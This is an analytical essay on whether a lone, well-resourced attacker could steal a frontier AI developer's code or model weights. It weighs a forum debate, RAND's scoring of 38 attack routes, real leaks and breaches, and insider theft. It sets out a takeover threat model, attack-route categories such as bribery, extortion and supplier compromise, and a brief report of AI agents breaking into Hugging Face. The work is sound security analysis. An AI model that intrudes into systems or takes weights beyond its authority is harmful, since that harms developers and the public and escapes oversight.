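# Could one well-resourced person succeed in an attack on an AI developer?

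## What is the claim, and what would count as success?

Theft of an artificial intelligence (AI) model means copying the model, or the knowledge needed to build it, without the consent of the company that made it. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have the most to lose because they train models at or near the most capable level of the day. They generally sell access to their best models but keep the models themselves private and limit what customers can do with them. A thief with a copy escapes those limits. Governments and criminal gangs are the obvious suspects, but people in AI safety have argued for several years about whether one person with money, skill and patience could also steal a model, and how likely that person would be to succeed.

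On 25 April 2021, a user called keti gave the boldest answer in *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. keti describes someone with the outlook of a mass shooter, who values harm for its own sake and will sacrifice a great deal to cause it. Such a person can kill a small number of people with a gun, but might do far more damage with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do nearly any intellectual work a human can.

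### The argument and its numbers

keti argues that the attacker must acquire the information needed to create AGI and then be the first to use it to destroy or take over the world. Much AI research is public and may provide that information. If the crucial information is private, the attacker can take a job at the company that holds it, or steal it. keti doubts that ordinary information security would stop the theft, because someone trying to take over the world will take risks that a criminal after money will not, such as physical intrusion and coercion, and the company may not have planned for that. keti expects that, to be first, the attacker would assemble hijacked computers cheaply, prepare in advance and skip the safety testing that slows a responsible developer down.

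keti then puts a number on the story. Three conditions must hold. At least one malicious actor exists. At least one such actor can acquire the code for the AGI. At least one who has acquired it can use it to establish a "singleton", a single agent in control of the world. keti gives each condition a probability of 0.5:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/8

The 1/8 figure assumes a "hard takeoff", a jump in AI capability so fast that whoever gets there first may have an insurmountable lead before anyone else can respond. keti gives no figure for a slower takeoff, in which rivals and governments would have time to react.

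None of the three probabilities of 0.5 is based on a measurement. keti chose them because each condition seemed about as likely to be true as false, and asked what could justify much lower values. That question is reasonable, but small changes in the three guesses can change their product a lot. The product is 12.5% at 0.5 each, 2.7% at 0.3 each, and 0.1% at 0.1 each.

The phrase "at least one" matters more to the argument than the one-half probabilities do, because it makes the 1/8 an estimate about all the world's would-be attackers taken together. If such attackers exist, keti's second and third conditions imply a 25% chance that at least one of them succeeds. A lone attacker would then have a 25% chance. Ten equally able attackers working independently would each need a chance of only about 2.8% to produce the same total, and a hundred would each need about 0.3%. So a reader could accept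 the 1/8 and still deny that any particular attacker has a chance above 1%.

### The quarrel over one percent

keti made the claim about the particular attacker later, in the comments under the post. One commenter there, "the critic" from here on, began with everybody alive. Perhaps 1% of people would act malevolently if they had AGI, the critic guessed, taking the estimated share of psychopaths in the population, but nearly all of them have almost no chance of getting near it. The exceptions were few. A very rich, very corrupt businessman might have a 1% chance, and somebody on the core development team might have as much as 50%. The critic admitted to throwing these numbers around "wildly".

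keti was not convinced that most people's chances are so poor, since theft, extortion and hacking are all things that a normal person could do. The critic answered with a worked case: a sadistic version of the critic. This imaginary villain has a university education, knows people who work in AI and stands two introductions away from some key figures, which would put the villain in about the 98th percentile of sadists for ability to obtain AGI. The critic still put the chance at about 0.01%, even with the greatest effort.

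keti replied that a typical, highly motivated malicious actor would have a "much higher than 1% probability of succeeding". A proviso came with it. If mainstream AI research took security against such people very seriously, their chance would be very low; keti was not sure that it would. This is the disputed estimate, and it is conditional on the state of the defences from the start.

The critic then described the best plan they could think of, which was to befriend a famous technology executive and betray him. The plan requires meeting the executive at all (a 1% chance), becoming a trusted ally over the years (0.5%), his company reaching AGI first (2%), and using the trusted position to commit a theft (5%).

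0.01 × 0.005 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00000005, or one in 20 million

That was the best the critic could offer after a couple of hours' thought. The critic supposed that total commitment might shorten the odds to 10,000 to one, the same 0.01% given earlier.

The chain is a weak guide to what an attacker can do, because it estimates the odds of only one plan, and not an especially good one. An attacker could look for a better plan, and the critic's own two figures, which differ by a factor of 2,000, give an idea of how much that could improve the odds. The 2% also applies only to an attacker who picks a company years ahead. Waiting until the leader is obvious removes it, which by itself raises the chance of success to one in 400,000. keti's reasoning, by contrast, overstates what an attacker can do. keti points out that attackers need only one opening, while a defender must guard many. That is true,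 but one opening gets a person into a building or a network, which is still far from controlling an AGI.

Much of the disagreement is about which people to count. The critic suggested that the two of them might not disagree, because one was considering "literally everybody on the planet" and the other only people with a reasonable shot. The critic's near-zero estimate is surely right for the average person with bad intentions, but keti was talking about somebody very motivated and reasonably capable, with perhaps decades to train. By the end, the critic could agree that most of the danger lies with a few highly competent people who are close to the technology or could get at it through bribery, extortion or force.

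The businessman is closest to the "well-resourced individual" of the title, but the 1% estimate for him is ambiguous. keti asked whether it meant the chance that a given businessman would cause a catastrophe, and thought the chance would be a lot higher if he tried, since he could hire criminals to do the work. As a hypothetical example, if only one in ten such businessmen would ever try, an overall chance of 1% means a 10% chance that one who tries would cause a catastrophe.

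Even after this sorting, the critic and keti still disagree about two questions of fact, which evidence can bear on. The critic had no hacking skills and did not expect to learn enough to be useful within a couple of decades, while keti thought a motivated and reasonably capable person could become proficient. The critic also refused to hire a hacker, reasonably worried that the hacker might keep the prize, while keti saw hiring one as the natural choice for a rich person.

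### What there is to steal

Both sides spoke of getting "the code", as though an AGI were a single program, which was a common way to picture it at the time. A year earlier, Bergal (2020) had written in *AGI in a vulnerable world* that large AI organisations were not well equipped to keep software secret from "motivated and well-resourced actors". She was most worried about a future in which software limits progress more than computing power does, and in which the computing power available to individuals grows quickly. For the AI systems that companies sell, "the code" covers several assets, some far more useful to a lone thief than others.

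Code in the strict sense is the set of written instructions by which a company trains and runs a model. The model weights are the numbers that the model learns in training, and they store its abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work because they condense everything the developer spent on data, research and compute (the processing power needed to train or run a model). Training takes enormous amounts of compute. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, though later models have long since overtaken both.

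Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference, and it is far cheaper per use. The same report put it at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process (three words make about four tokens). Someone who has the weights needs only compute for inference and the model's architecture, the structure it had before training began, which they may be able to work out from the weights. They can run the model on other machines, outside the developer's monitoring, and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A thief with the code but not the weights would have to pay for the training again, a difference of tens of millions of dollars at 2024 prices that the phrase "getting the code" obscures.

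Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These are open-weight models, and there is no point in stealing one.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and design know-how that make a model better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND study of weights, includes among them new architectures, better ways of preparing data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it faster. These insights are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months because of better methods. They are also hard to secure, since they exist in documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are short enough to pass on in a conversation.

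Yet for one person working alone, an insight is usually worth less than a set of weights. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a thief can use stolen weights at once, whereas a stolen training recipe is valuable only to somebody with the compute, data and engineers to follow it. They allow for two exceptions. The thief could sell the recipe to a richer party, or a small team or even an individual could use some of the cheaper techniques, those applied after the main training, to strengthen a model that is already public.

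### Four meanings of success

An attacker could claim success at several points, four of which matter here. Entry means getting into the developer's systems. Possession means holding a copy of something valuable, above all the weights. Use means running the model without the developer's limits. Catastrophe means causing mass harm with the model or seizing control. keti's 1/8 refers to catastrophe, but the critic asked about "obtaining AGI", which is closer to possession, so they were comparing percentages for different events as well as different people.

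An intrusion at OpenAI early in 2023 shows that an attacker can achieve the first without the second. Someone got into an online forum that employees used for confidential discussion and took details about the design of the company's technology. Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, relying on anonymous sources in The New York Times, that the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. The company told Business Insider that the hacker was a private individual with no government ties and that the breach had not affected its source code repositories. This is about as close as the public record comes to keti's scenario: apparently one person gained entry to a leading developer and took some algorithmic insights, but got no weights and so had no model to run. The case is evidence that an individual can achieve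 entry, but not that one can achieve any of the other three.

A second case complicates the order. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which it considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks, and offered it to a limited number of companies for testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum were using it the same day. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that they kept using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and that Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through an outside vendor's environment. The reports describe people running the model, not copying its weights. That falls short of use in the sense above, because a developer can monitor or cut off a model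 that it or its partners host but can't recall a stolen copy.

Outsiders have also gained possession of leading models. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Anyone who found the files could then keep and run the model, but no catastrophe followed, because those models were too weak to cause one. A future model might be strong enough, but the danger would then depend on what it can do and what everyone else has by that time, and very little on the thief's skill.

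keti's scenario also has a difficulty in its last step that the word "first" conceals. Whoever steals a model from a developer gets it after the developer has it. The thief therefore starts behind, and has to overtake the victim by being more reckless or by finding more compute. keti expected both. Still, a successful burglary does not make either of them likely, and the step needs a probability of its own.

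Invented numbers show how steeply an attacker's chances can fall from one stage to the next. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of entry, a 5% chance of reaching and copying the weights once inside, a 50% chance of running them afterwards, and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with a model of that generation. The overall chance is then 3% for possession, 1.5% for use and 0.0015%, or about one in 67,000, for catastrophe. keti's "much higher than 1%" is true of this attacker for entry, arguable for possession and use, and false by a wide margin for catastrophe. Expert estimates need the same caution. When Nevo and colleagues score how feasible various kinds of attack are, they count an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief never gets them.

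### Who counts as well resourced

"One person" may mean a hobbyist working for a weekend or a billionaire with a staff. Nevo and colleagues sort attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by people, time, money, equipment and prior access. Each class includes the abilities of those below it, and only the lowest three matter for an individual.

| Class | Who carries out the operation | Time | Budget | What they start with |
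|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, from outside | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access |
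| OC3, from inside | An insider, with far less money and expertise | Not specified | Not specified | Significant access to sensitive resources |

An insider is someone whose job already gives them access to a developer's systems or knowledge, such as a senior researcher. Nevo and colleagues put a disgruntled employee in the same class as a crime syndicate because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures overlap only in part. The line between insider and outsider is not always clear. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group that gained access to Mythos was a third-party contractor.

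The critic in the forum quarrel, who had no hacking skills, ranks below OC1. keti's self-taught attacker would reach OC2 in skill but fits the scale badly, because the classes measure time spent on the operation itself. OC2 assumes a few weeks, while keti's attacker may spend years, though still working alone.

The rich businessman belongs in OC3 even if he has never written code, because the scale ranks operations and he can buy one. A million dollars pays ten professionals $25,000 a month each for four months. It does not quickly buy the infrastructure that a standing criminal group has built over years, so he would do better to hire such a group than to assemble his own. He could also pay an employee of the developer, which would also put him in OC3. Either way, he faces the critic's problem, because anyone he hires could talk or keep the weights.

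More money would not get him much beyond OC3. An OC4 operation is comparable to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million, a state's legal cover and its power to intercept communications. An OC5 operation is comparable to 1,000 people, some with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion. A billionaire could pay an OC4 operation's staff himself, but he could not normally buy legal cover or a national interception system. Applied to a well-resourced individual, keti's claim is therefore that one person who pays for an OC3 operation, or who works inside the company, has a chance well above 1% of taking a frontier developer's weights and running them without limits. The chance that catastrophe would follow is a separate and far less certain estimate.

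## How hard is it for an outsider to take a developer's code or weights?

An outsider who wants a developer's weights first needs a way into the company's network, or into the network of a supplier the company trusts. The account or machine they start with will rarely have permission to read the weights, so they have to gain wider permissions and find out where the weights are. Then they have to copy the files and move them elsewhere before the security staff notice and shut them out.

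### Weights, code and smaller secrets

The difficulty depends heavily on what the outsider wants to take. Weights are large. Nevo and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4's weights fill terabytes of storage (a terabyte is a trillion bytes), and they expected later models to be much larger. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second, and more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. A thief with a fast connection could finish in one night if nobody noticed. But security staff can watch for a transfer of that size, and if the developer limits the traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights, the thief needs weeks.

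Few people need a copy of the weights. Most employees who work with a model only have to send it inputs and read its outputs, so the developer can give them an interface that doesn't release the weights. But the developer can't isolate every copy, because customers expect the model to be online at all hours, and the machines that serve them have to be connected to the outside world. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues were still urging frontier developers to move all copies of the weights to a limited number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access, neither of which the industry had fully done.

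Source code is far smaller than model weights. Anthropic once accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 files of its code, more than 500,000 lines, for about three hours, according to Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. At 40 characters a line, that would be about 20 megabytes. A home connection can download 20 megabytes in seconds, and a two-terabyte model is 100,000 times larger. Programmers also need to read code to do their jobs, so more people and machines are likely to have copies of it than of the weights.

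The design of a model is smaller still. Nevo and colleagues consider it harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can memorise it, and because both the researchers who improve the model and the engineers who make it run faster have to know it. Passwords and access keys are the smallest of all, and may be a single line of text. They are no use on their own, but they can open the systems where everything else is stored. Training data is even bulkier than the weights (GPT-4's was rumoured to be over ten terabytes), but a thief has less reason to want it because developers take much of it from public sources or buy it from data sellers.

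For somebody working alone, then, the things that are easiest to take tend to be the least useful.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

Nevo and colleagues made the fullest expert assessment of how an attacker might reach the weights. They interviewed 32 people, 18 of whom worked or had worked at frontier AI companies: 14 senior staff (eight of them in security) and four independent experts. The other 14 were six government specialists in information security, six prominent security experts from industry and two specialists in insider threats.

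The team listed 38 routes in nine categories. A route qualified if the team found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public. The team then scored each route from 1 to 5 for each of the five classes of attacker. A 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, a 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to a 5, which means more than 80%.

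The experts gave their own estimates, criticised the team's tentative scores and then debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the routes, so each score typically reflects fewer than 32 opinions. Some offered ranges or remarks instead of single numbers. RAND describes the results as rough averages. The team disregarded an expert's score where known attacks contradicted it.

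The table gives the highest score of any route in each category, for the three classes that an individual could belong to or pay for.

| Category of attack | Number of routes | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code on the company's machines | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Misusing existing login credentials | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
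| Going round the main security system | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Reaching isolated networks or intercepting data | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Physical access | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Going through suppliers | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Working on people, for example by bribery or extortion | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Amateurs (OC1) do badly, scoring 1 on 28 of the 38 routes and never more than 3. A skilled individual with several weeks and $10,000 (OC2) does somewhat better, scoring 1 on 23 routes and 3 or more on five, two of which reach 4. Scores rise much more at OC3, where attackers score 3 or more on 19 routes and at least 4 on 13 of them.

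Most of that jump is in the categories where an attacker can use money and organisation in place of personal skill. Between OC2 and OC3, the best score for attacking through suppliers rises from 2 to 4, and the best score for influencing people rises from 1 to 4. This favours the rich businessman of the forum quarrel over keti's self-taught attacker, who has years to work but no staff. keti also expected a reckless attacker to gain from physical intrusion and coercion. The scores support this for coercion, since extortion gets a 4 at OC3, but not for physical intrusion, since an armed break-in gets a 1 for all three classes.

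However, some of the OC3 scores overstate what an outsider could do, because the class also includes insiders and each score describes whichever member is best placed to carry out the attack. For example, the score for direct physical access to sensitive machines rises from 1 at OC2 to 3 at OC3. A criminal syndicate may be better than a lone hacker at breaking in, but an employee who is allowed in has easier access than either.

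Nine routes still score 1 at OC3 (Nevo and colleagues count eight in their text). One is model extraction, which would in principle let a thief work out the weights from the model's answers without breaking in. Distillation, a related method that trains an imitation on those answers, scores 2. So in 2024 neither looked like a shortcut for an individual. The experts agreed that their scores for AI-specific attacks were very uncertain, and Nevo and colleagues marked all five routes of this kind as liable to change very rapidly.

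### What a score means

A 4 at OC3 means that a single operation by a crime syndicate has a 60% to 80% chance of succeeding at that one kind of attack, not that the syndicate has that chance of stealing a model. Success may be only a step towards the weights. For example, taking control of a company laptop counts if the attacker could use it to get closer to the weights, but not if it is a random laptop with no useful permissions.

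The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only the security measures that are available everywhere, roughly the lowest of RAND's five security levels. Where an attack exists to defeat a particular defence, they assumed that the company had that defence. They worked from a definition in which the attacker is the most capable in the class. A note to the scores uses the word "arbitrary" instead, which would be a lower bar, but the definition is fuller than the note.

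Such a score can be far from the chance of a theft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that stealing the weights takes four steps and that the attacker has a 70% chance of success at each step once the earlier ones have worked. 70% is the middle of the band for a score of 4.

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

The chance of the whole theft is 24%. It falls to 6% if each step has a chance of 50%, and to less than 1% if each has a chance of 30%. Alternatives work in the other direction. An attacker with five independent ways of attempting the same step, each with a 30% chance, has a much better chance that at least one of them works:

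1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

In a real attack, the steps and the alternative routes are not independent. A company that has neglected one defence has often neglected others, which helps the attacker, while a failed attempt may raise an alarm and make the next one harder. Estimating the chance of theft from the 38 scores would require knowing which routes lead to which others and how success at one changes the odds at the next. Nevo and colleagues did not try to estimate that.

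They do warn that in most cases vulnerability to a single attack route can compromise an organisation's security. This is keti's point that attackers need only one opening, made here by people who defend companies for a living. It is still a better argument that an attacker could get in than that they could obtain the code or weights.

The definition also biases the scores in both directions. A frontier developer ought to be better defended than an average technology company, so the scores probably overstate an outsider's chances against one. It is hard to know by how much, since Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies had all invested heavily in security and still had severe breaches. But each score also includes the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the costs and the risk. Most criminals want to stay free to enjoy the money, which keti's attacker does not care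 about, so a low score that partly reflects ordinary criminals' reluctance (the armed break-in is the obvious candidate) may understate what this attacker could do.

The main problem with using these scores to settle the dispute over one percent is that the scale is too coarse. A score of 1 covers everything from zero to 20%, including both the critic's 0.01% and a 15% chance, which keti could fairly call "much higher than 1%". So even if the experts had scored the whole theft rather than its parts, a 1 for the lone hacker would not have shown which of them was right.

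The scores are still useful for comparing attackers, and the experts disagreed much less about OC1 to OC3 than about states. They also disagreed less about the digital categories than about physical access, suppliers and people. But the businessman gains most over the lone hacker in those last three categories, so the case that money helps a great deal rests on some of the most disputed scores in the study.

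### How leading weights have got out

Actual incidents avoid the problem of definition, because it is clear whether somebody has the file. In both leaks of leading models that Nevo and colleagues mention, people obtained the leaked weights and used them. In early 2023 Meta was sharing its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for it, and in March somebody put the weights online. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a model close to GPT-4 in performance had leaked, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

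In both leaks, the weights got out through people the developer had given them to, so no outsider had to defeat the developer's security. The leaks show that weights spread easily once they are outside the company, but they are poor evidence of how hard it is to take weights from a company that shares them with nobody.

As of November 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider stealing the complete weights of a frontier model whose developer had kept them private.

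### Thefts of code and conversation

Outsiders have had more success with code. In early 2022, Lapsus$, a hacking group whose known members included teenagers, stole source code from several large technology companies. One was Microsoft, which confirmed that March that the group had taken code through what it called limited access. Lapsus$ did not take a model's weights. Still, a few young people with no government behind them stole code from a company with one of the world's best-funded security departments, which makes it hard to maintain that only states can steal from a company of that size.

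Only the 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum involved one outsider acting against a frontier developer, and that intruder took less than was taken in the other cases. Lapsus$ was a group, and the people behind the LLaMA and Mistral leaks already had legitimate access or got the files from somebody who did.

### Access without a copy

In April 2026, a handful of people reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model without permission. They had a working model but not its weights, whereas a thief usually has the weights but no working model. The episode shows that a restriction on customers is only as effective as the security of everyone who helps to run the model. But AI Engineering Signal (2026), a newsletter for software engineers, goes too far in concluding that a leak of this kind makes the arguments for restricting dangerous models "collapse". Anthropic could still withdraw the model from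 these few people. If the weights had been public, millions could have used it permanently.

Outsiders can sometimes use an unreleased model without attacking the developer. According to Value The Markets, GPT-5.5 and several other unreleased models briefly appeared in the menu of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and some paying customers tried the new flagship before OpenAI removed their access. The model stayed under OpenAI's control, and the customers did not get its weights.

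### The breaches at Fireworks AI

The closest outsiders are publicly known to have come to stealing weights by breaking in was at Fireworks AI in October 2026. Fireworks runs AI models, mostly open-weight ones, for more than 10,000 customers and is not a frontier developer. Its machines therefore hold other companies' data and adapted models.

On 6 October Fireworks found that somebody was using its internal credentials without authorisation. On 24 October intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider and ran their own job there. Investigators attributed the earlier breach to a well-known criminal group that was after money, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Fireworks did not say who was behind the later one. The later breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer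 data, according to an unnamed person quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article.

The intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal connects this to the breach of early October, while the Russian business magazine Инк lists model weights among the losses from the later breach. Either way, the intruders got in and obtained parts of some customers' models. Since Fireworks deals in open models, those parts probably came from adapted versions of models that anybody can download. A partial set of weights is of little use without the rest, and there is no public evidence that the intruders ran anything they took.

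Uber, the software company Notion and the coding company Cursor each traced an incident of their own to Fireworks, although David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, cautions that none of the public statements confirms that one intrusion caused all three. Uber notified almost 150,000 drivers that somebody had taken their personal data. At Cursor, an intruder copied stored data using a key that the company had issued to Fireworks. The data contained more credentials, which gave access to archived code repositories (Network Security Magazine, *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*). Cursor said that the intruder did not affect its production systems or its customers' code repositories.

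In Cursor's case, one small secret led to larger ones. The intruder moved from a supplier to a customer, used a key to get source code, and then used another stolen credential to put a tampered copy of an Anthropic programming extension in Cursor's online marketplace. The marketplace served the copy for about 11 hours, to at most 5,000 users.

A breach at a supplier can also yield very little. In November 2025 OpenAI told some of its customers that hackers had broken into Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic for it. The hackers got names, email addresses and locations, but no payment details and none of the text that customers had sent to OpenAI's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). They did not get into OpenAI itself. Nevo and colleagues had given OC3 attackers only a 2, or a chance of 20% to 40%, at reaching weights through vendors that hold a company's information. The Mixpanel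 and Fireworks cases do not contradict that score, because vendors get breached often enough but usually don't hold the weights.

AI agents, as well as people, now break into computer systems. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials.

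### Why there is no success rate

An outsider's chance of obtaining a closed frontier model may be low, but this record isn't enough to show that. Although outsiders have got into several AI companies and none is known to have left with such a model, nobody knows how many people have tried. Companies rarely announce an attack that they stopped early. Even a complete list of attacks would include many by people who wanted customer data or money and never looked for the weights.

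There is some reason to think that few criminals have looked for weights to steal. Fireworks connected its breaches to a trade that security firms call LLMjacking, in which criminals take over a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Greig reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that some victims lost $1 million before they cut off the access. A criminal who can resell access at a victim's expense has little reason to steal terabytes of weights and pay to run them. Someone who wants to do harm without the developer watching has a much better reason, but there may have been very few such people so far.

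Successful thefts may also be missing from the record, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Nevo and colleagues warn that the publicly known attacks are only a subset of those that take place. They mainly have state operations in mind, which often go undiscovered for years, and a lone thief would probably be worse at hiding. Even so, the public didn't learn of the intrusion into OpenAI's forum until the year after it happened.

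Early accounts can also be wrong about what the intruders took. David notes that when Fireworks first disclosed the breach of 6 October, it said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November, after an outside security firm had investigated, Fireworks reported that the intruders had reached both. Anyone counting cases in October would have recorded this one only as a break-in.

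Suppose, though, that every attempt and every theft did become public. A clean record would still need to be a long one to settle an argument about 1%. If each serious attempt on a developer's weights had a 1% chance of success, 30 independent attempts would all fail about 74% of the time:

0.99³⁰ = 0.74

Thirty failures would be good evidence against a 10% chance of success per attempt, since 0.9³⁰ is only 0.04, but almost none against a 1% chance. At 1%, it would take about 300 attempts to bring the probability of an unbroken run of failures down to 5%, or about 600 if half of all thefts went unnoticed. These would have to be attempts by capable people to steal the weights of a well-defended company, and the public record contains no count of those.

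## How much does help from inside change the odds?

An outsider has to get into the network, gain wider permissions, find the weights, copy them and move the copy out. An employee already has an account, a badge and some idea of where things are, and nobody is surprised to see them at work. Access of this kind removes several barriers at once, and because the chances at each stage multiply, the effect is large. Take somebody with a 30% chance at each of the five stages, a figure chosen only for illustration:

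0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0024

If the same person has a job that covers the first three stages, only two remain:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

Inside help raises the chance of success from about 0.2% to 9% with no increase in the attacker's skill. An employee with no budget can rank beside a crime syndicate in OC3 because the syndicate spends months and money getting what the employee was given on the first day. The experts RAND consulted for its 2024 study disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

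But how much an insider improves the odds depends on their job. Most employees can send a model questions but can't read its weights. In the example above, someone in sales skips only the first stage and has a 0.8% chance of success. A lone attacker therefore needs to be, or to control, an employee with the right access, either by already having the job, getting hired, paying an employee or threatening one.

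### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft by an existing employee is Linwei Ding's. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. Prosecutors alleged that he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first charges in March 2024. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that a later indictment put the number of files at more than 1,000.

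Ding allegedly evaded Google's automated checks for data leaving its network. He also spent five of those months in China, where he attended investor meetings for a start-up that had offered him the job of chief technology officer. He later founded his own company there, Zhisuan. According to prosecutors cited in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, so that he would appear to be at the office. He still had his job in December 2023, more than 18 months after the first upload. That month he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

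The files described the custom chips and networking hardware that Google uses to train and serve large models, and the software that makes thousands of those chips work as one supercomputer. The secrets in the case did not include model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government.

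Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September 2026 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

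The judge's August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing, the same judge called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". If both descriptions are fair, a persistent but clumsy employee copied secrets for about a year from a company with one of the largest security budgets in the world. That is good evidence that an insider can get possession of secrets. A more careful thief might have done better and might never have appeared in a court record.

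The Ding case is much weaker evidence about whether an insider could use what he stole. Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, but he would have needed chips, engineers and a great deal of capital. His company, Zhisuan, is now defunct. His lawyers argued at trial that there was no proof he had commercialised the material, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026).

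Disputes between AI companies also usually involve know-how rather than model weights. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to obtain its secrets, which OpenAI denied. These are allegations by a competitor, so they are much weaker evidence than Ding's conviction, but they illustrate why an employee would take know-how rather than weights. A new employer already has the computers and staff needed to use the know-how, whereas a lone attacker has no such employer.

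### Getting hired

In *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, keti suggested that an outsider can apply for a job at a developer, and warned that if malicious applicants "act like decent people", their intentions may be extremely hard to detect.

Intelligence services have long placed recruits in jobs inside the organizations they target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this as costly but highly effective once the recruit is in place. A state can train many candidates before it chooses a target, and only one needs to get the job. An individual has one candidate, who must be good enough at AI research or engineering to be hired by a company that rejects most applicants, and must then be given work close to the model weights.

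RAND's 2024 scores don't rule out success by an attacker who spends five years building a real career, because they are for only a few weeks' work. Within that limit, no method of working on people scored above 1 for a skilled individual (OC2). The long-term attacker would also earn a salary throughout, which could cover the cost of the preparation.

keti's proposed remedy was a thorough security clearance for anyone who works on AGI. A background check can turn up a criminal record or a false CV, but it can't find an intention that the applicant has never acted on or told anyone about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend screening new staff, and they still concede that planted employees are difficult to detect even at a company with defences meant for states. They rely more on limiting what any one employee can reach.

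The time it takes to reach a useful position probably stops more inside attackers than vetting does. An attacker who needs years to get there may change their mind, make friends at work or start to enjoy being well paid, though nobody knows how often that happens.

### Paying someone

A rich outsider can pay someone who already works at the developer instead of building a career there. Espionage has many examples of insiders selling information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets for money, and the US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for passing information to China in exchange for bribes. The bribes can be small. One of those sailors took less than $15,000 and was sentenced to 27 months in prison.

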